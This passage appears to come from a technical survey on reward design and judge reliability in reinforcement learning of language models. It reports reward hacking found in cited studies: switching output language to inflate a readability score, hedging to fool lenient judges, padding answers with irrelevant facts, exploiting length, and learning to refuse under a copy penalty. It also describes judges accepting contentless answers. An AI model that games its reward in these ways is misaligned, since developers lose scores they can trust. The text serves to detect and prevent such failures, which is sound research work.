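The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to the starting model's.

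| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
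| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Chen and colleagues warn that a reward for precision alone leads to short answers with little detail, but in this table's precision-only run, the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. The 1 added to the denominator may have helped, since it limits an answer with a single supported claim to a score of 0.5. Their supervised training before reinforcement learning fits the warning better. They used the most precise of ten sampled answers as the target, and the number of supported claims fell to 17.5.

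Answers became less relevant in the precision-only run, and adding the detail reward made them even less relevant. Precision and the number of supported claims both went up, while the win rate dropped to 36.9%. When the researchers read the answers, they found more true but general statements that had little to do with the question. A developer who looked only at the two factual measures would have picked this model as the best of the five.

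The relevance reward raised the win rate to 54.4% but lowered precision by 1.6 points. The paper's main model uses this setup, so its headline gain of 23.1 points in precision comes from a reward that gives detail zero weight. When the reward included all three parts, the result depended on their weights, and the irrelevant material returned at $\lambda=0.1$.

Chen and colleagues also trained a version with DPO, using pairs of answers that differed in precision but had similar lengths. It reached almost the same precision (67.8%), but its win rate was only 37.8%. Matching the pairs for length did not protect answer quality, much as matching them for copying did not stop Pham and colleagues' model from learning to copy. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a reward similar to Chen and colleagues', adding a general preference score, a format check and a length penalty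 to its factual score.

### When one reward drowns out another

A problem with adding rewards together is that GRPO mostly follows whichever reward varies most within the group, as Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) showed in *MO-GRPO*. Suppose one judge grades support from 0 to 2 and another grades readability from 0 to 10. If four sampled answers cover every combination of the best and worst grades, the standard deviations are 1 for support and 5 for readability.

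| Answer | Support | Readability | Sum | GRPO advantage | Normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, readable | 2 | 10 | 12 | +1.18 | +2 |
| Supported, hard to read | 2 | 0 | 2 | −0.78 | 0 |
| Unsupported, readable | 0 | 10 | 10 | +0.78 | 0 |
| Unsupported, hard to read | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.18 | −2 |

GRPO raises the probability of the readable but unsupported answer and lowers that of the supported but clumsy one. When two rewards are uncorrelated, as here, each one's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of their sum, which gives 0.20 for support and 0.98 for readability.

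The remedy in *MO-GRPO* is to normalise each reward before adding. If $R_{k,j}$ is the $k$-th reward of answer $j$,

$$\hat A_j=\sum_k\frac{R_{k,j}-\text{mean}(R_k)}{\text{std}(R_k)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the answers in the group. In the example, both rewards now have a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage.

Ichihara and colleagues tested this on English-to-Chinese translation with a three-billion-parameter Llama model. The rewards were BLEURT, a learned score of similarity to a reference translation, and a readability score. Under ordinary GRPO, the model learned to raise its readability score by not writing in Chinese. In their Japanese experiment, an English sentence scored 0.99 for Japanese readability. The table shows the Chinese results with and without a large penalty for output in another language. The win rates are based on GPT-4o-mini's judgments.

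| Training | Not in Chinese | Win rate over starting model | Not in Chinese, with penalty | Win rate, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 50.0% | 14.7% | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

The penalty fixed ordinary GRPO almost completely, so a developer who knows about a loophole can close it with a penalty. The main advantage of separate normalisation is that it worked without anyone having to notice the loophole. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, failed as badly as GRPO (70.7% not in Chinese). The problem therefore comes from adding rewards with unequal spread.

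Separate normalisation also has drawbacks. It cancels any weight the developer applies beforehand, so the bonus of 0.05 that Zhou and colleagues gave for faithful reasoning would count as much as a correct answer. Developers would have to apply such weights after normalising, which Ichihara and colleagues suggest but did not test. Separate normalisation also magnifies noise. If all the answers in a group are equally faithful but a checker's scores differ by 0.01, those meaningless differences count as much as real ones would. Fixing each reward's scale in advance from earlier data avoids this, and in one experiment it prevented the hacking nearly as well as separate normalisation did.

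Normalisation also cannot resolve a real conflict between goals. When Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that favours long answers with a reward for matching a reference's length, their method left both scores close to where they started.

A second team's results suggest that the benefit of normalising each reward separately may take time to appear. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, trained a model to write research reports, with an LLM judge grading each report on several criteria. After one pass through the data, GRPO on the summed grades scored 42.8 and GDPO, which normalises each grade separately, scored 40.6. After two passes, GRPO had fallen to 41.2 and GDPO had risen to 50.7. However, the same judge supplied the training reward and the test scores.

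### Screening answers before grading them

A sum lets a high score on one part pay for a failure on another. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO*, used multiplication to prevent this. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model to answer questions about whole books by searching the text and keeping notes. An LLM judge compared each answer with a short reference. In early experiments the policy often found ways to fool the judge, so the team put a screen in front of it. Simple rules and a separate judge call look for hedging, vagueness, stray control tokens and excessive length. With $S=1$ for an answer that passes and 0 for one that doesn't, the reward is

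$$R=S\,\big(\lambda_S+Y+\lambda_M M+\lambda_C[1-(Y-p)^2]\big)$$

Here $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer, $M$ is 1 for well-kept notes, and $p$ is the model's stated confidence. An answer that fails the screen gets no reward, even if it contains the correct name.

Hedging is a natural way to exploit a lenient judge. If the reference is "Bob Dylan", the reply "It could be Bob Dylan or Joan Baez" includes the right answer without committing to it. The screen rejects such replies, and the last term lets the model express doubt separately. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 25% still gets 94% of that term, while one with full confidence gets none. But when passages conflict, "one source says 2015 and another says 2016" may be the most faithful answer, and a screen like this one could reject it.

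Accuracy rose from 36.9% for the untrained model to 67.8% for the full system. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a version without the screen, so its share of the gain is unknown. In one run, the policy exploited answer length despite the screen, and the team had to tighten the limit.

The paper's sample transcript also shows an error that this kind of grading ignores. Asked where a character travels after his health improves, the model first answers that he goes to New York and dies there, then that he goes to Paris and dies there. The evaluating judge marked the second answer correct because the destination was right. At least one of the deaths must be wrong, but the judge was instructed to look for contradictions only with the short reference.

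### How often judges accept wrong answers

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards, mostly in mathematics and programming. In one of them, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), an LLM judge accepted 33.6% of wrong solutions to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong solutions but rejected 10.4% of correct ones.

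Judges can also accept responses that contain no answer. Gupta and Joshi summarise tests from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) in which OpenAI's o1 accepted such responses 6.0% of the time on average, GPT-4o 14.6%, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% and Llama-3-70B 80.6%. These models date from 2024, and newer judges can do much better. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), a Qwen model from 2026 rejected nearly every kind of contentless response.

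A judge's reliability also depends on what it can compare an answer with. According to *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a judge with no reference answer accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, but only 1.2% when it first had to commit to its own answer. Chen and colleagues' relevance judge also writes its own answer before comparing.

Even with a high error rate, training still moves in the right direction if the errors are random, though more slowly. A judge that rewards 33.6% of wrong solutions and rejects 16.2% of correct ones rewards correct solutions 83.8% of the time, so the average difference in reward between correct and wrong solutions is about half what a perfect judge would give. In one study in the survey, a seven-billion-parameter model reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards.

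Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are far more harmful, even when they are rare at first. In another study, five of ten training runs against an LLM judge collapsed, mostly into empty output.

A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a policy will exploit it. Lyu and colleagues trained policies against two related judges. On hard problems, the policies exploited the more accurate judge (97.9%) in all three runs and the less accurate one (93.3%) in only one. To predict which kind of bad answer a policy would exploit first, they multiplied how often the starting policy wrote each kind by how often the judge accepted it. The kind with the highest product came first in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred. The judge's error rate alone would have predicted the right kind in six of those runs.

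Developers should therefore test a judge on answers sampled from the model they intend to train. Exploitation started sooner in the experiment than it otherwise would have, because Lyu and colleagues had deliberately made the bad answers more common. When they didn't do this, they saw no exploitation within 300 training steps.

These judges compared mathematics answers with a reference, so their error rates can't be carried over to support checkers. Gupta and Joshi report that verifiers that output a score directly resisted simple tricks better than those that generate text, and MiniCheck outputs a score directly. But that resistance wouldn't have helped when Pham and colleagues' Llama model learned to write "A film was made", because the passages did support the sentence.

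### Scoring with a different judge

Trainers usually check by grading the trained model with a scorer that was not used in the reward. This detects gains that depend on quirks of the reward's own scorer. Roit and colleagues used the metric Q² in this way to check summaries from a model trained with an entailment reward.

A second judge can't detect a mistake it shares with the first. If two judges each accept 20% of unsupported claims and their errors are independent, only 4% of such claims get past both. If they make the same errors, the figure is 20% and the second judge adds nothing. Real judges are often closer to the second case. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges together provide about as much information as two independent votes. By the usual formula, that implies an average correlation of about 0.44 between their errors.

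So the choice of the second judge matters. Zhang and colleagues trained with one Qwen model and evaluated with a larger one, which may well have similar biases. Chen and colleagues separated the two judges better, using a Llama model for the relevance reward and GPT-4o for the final comparison. However, their training and test scores for precision both came from versions of VeriScore.

An older, specialised metric may be a more useful second check than another large language model. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, on pairs of translations that are hard to tell apart. For English into Chinese, it picked the translation people preferred 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. It did worse than GPT-4o on translations into English, so a developer would need to test such a metric on their own task.

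A trainer can also reword the trained model's answers without changing their meaning, then score them again with the original judge. In one experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared after rewording, which suggests that the policy had learned phrasing that the judge scored highly. This test misses any error that survives rewording, such as a false date that the judge marks as correct however it is phrased.

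A held-out scorer becomes less reliable as developers repeatedly use it to choose between models. If a developer trains ten versions and keeps the one that a second judge scores highest, the developer is doing best-of-N selection against that judge, and part of the winner's lead will be luck. Yang and colleagues tried ten settings of their method, and after the second pass the results ranged from 46.0 to 55.1. The best setting would need a fresh test, preferably with another judge, before anyone could treat 55.1 as a reliable estimate of its performance.

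### Blind comparison by people

People can catch failures that every automatic scorer misses. Human raters showed that Paulus and colleagues' highest-scoring summaries were the least readable, and that the longest answers in Li and colleagues' experiments were worse than the starting model's. In a blind comparison, raters see two answers to the same prompt in random order and don't know which model wrote which. Stock phrases can reveal which model wrote an answer, so Chang and colleagues had to delete openings such as "Certainly!".

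Paulus and colleagues asked raters only about readability and relevance, so the ratings can't show whether the summaries were accurate. Testing faithfulness requires giving raters the passages and asking them whether the passages support each claim and what the answer leaves out.

Small samples are the other weakness. With $n$ pairs and no ties, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about $98/\sqrt n$ percentage points, or roughly ten points for 100 pairs. Chen and colleagues' main model had a win rate of 54.4%, and confirming that a rate like that is above 50% would take about 500 pairs.

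Chen and colleagues did no human evaluation. They call the cost prohibitive, citing an estimate of $4 to verify the facts in one response. At that price, checking 50 answers from each of two models would cost $400. That sample should be enough to confirm a gain in precision anywhere near 23 points, because such a large effect doesn't need a large sample. Their training setup used 72 high-end GPUs, so $400 would have added little to the cost.

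### Length, copying and refusals

A short program can detect some warning signs, so developers can track them throughout training. Most of the examples in the table come from experiments by Pham and colleagues, where the faithfulness reward rose in every case.

| Measurement | Failure it detects | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | Qwen's answers becoming much shorter | Answers of normal length filled with true but irrelevant facts |
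| Share of words copied | Qwen copying most of its words | Llama's empty sentences, which copied almost nothing |
| Refusal rate | Mass refusals under the copy penalty | Qwen giving fewer correct answers while its refusals fell to zero |
| Share of known answers included | Qwen leaving out more of the correct answers | False details added to a correct answer |

The refusal rate is much more informative if the developer computes it separately for questions that the passages answer and questions that they don't, because a single average mixes wrong refusals with correct ones. Rajapakse and de Rijke's model refused more often on both kinds of question, which was right when the passages lacked the answer and wrong when they contained it.

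When a reward has several parts, the developer should also plot each one separately. In Ichihara and colleagues' translation runs under GRPO, readability rose while similarity to the reference fell, but the sum could still rise. Plotting how much each part varies within groups would show which part most influences GRPO's updates, and whether any part has stopped varying and so no longer affects training.

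Some reward curves can't show whether a model is improving. Yang and colleagues rewarded each report according to how many contests it won against other reports on the same question. Since every win is another report's loss, the average reward can stay the same even if all the reports get better or worse. The researchers therefore used the curve only to check that the program was working.

A single check of answer quality can come too early or too late in training to be useful. In two studies from Gupta and Joshi's survey, the reward and true performance diverged only after about 250 and 450 steps, respectively. Lyu and colleagues ran a separate answer checker every ten steps and never used its results as a reward. To test the checker, they graded 200 responses by hand without seeing its results. Their grades matched the checker's on 195, and the other five were correct answers in the wrong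 format.

Such measurements stay useful as warnings if the trainer keeps them out of the reward. When Pham and colleagues penalised copying, the model learned to refuse to answer, so low copying no longer meant that it was writing good answers of its own.
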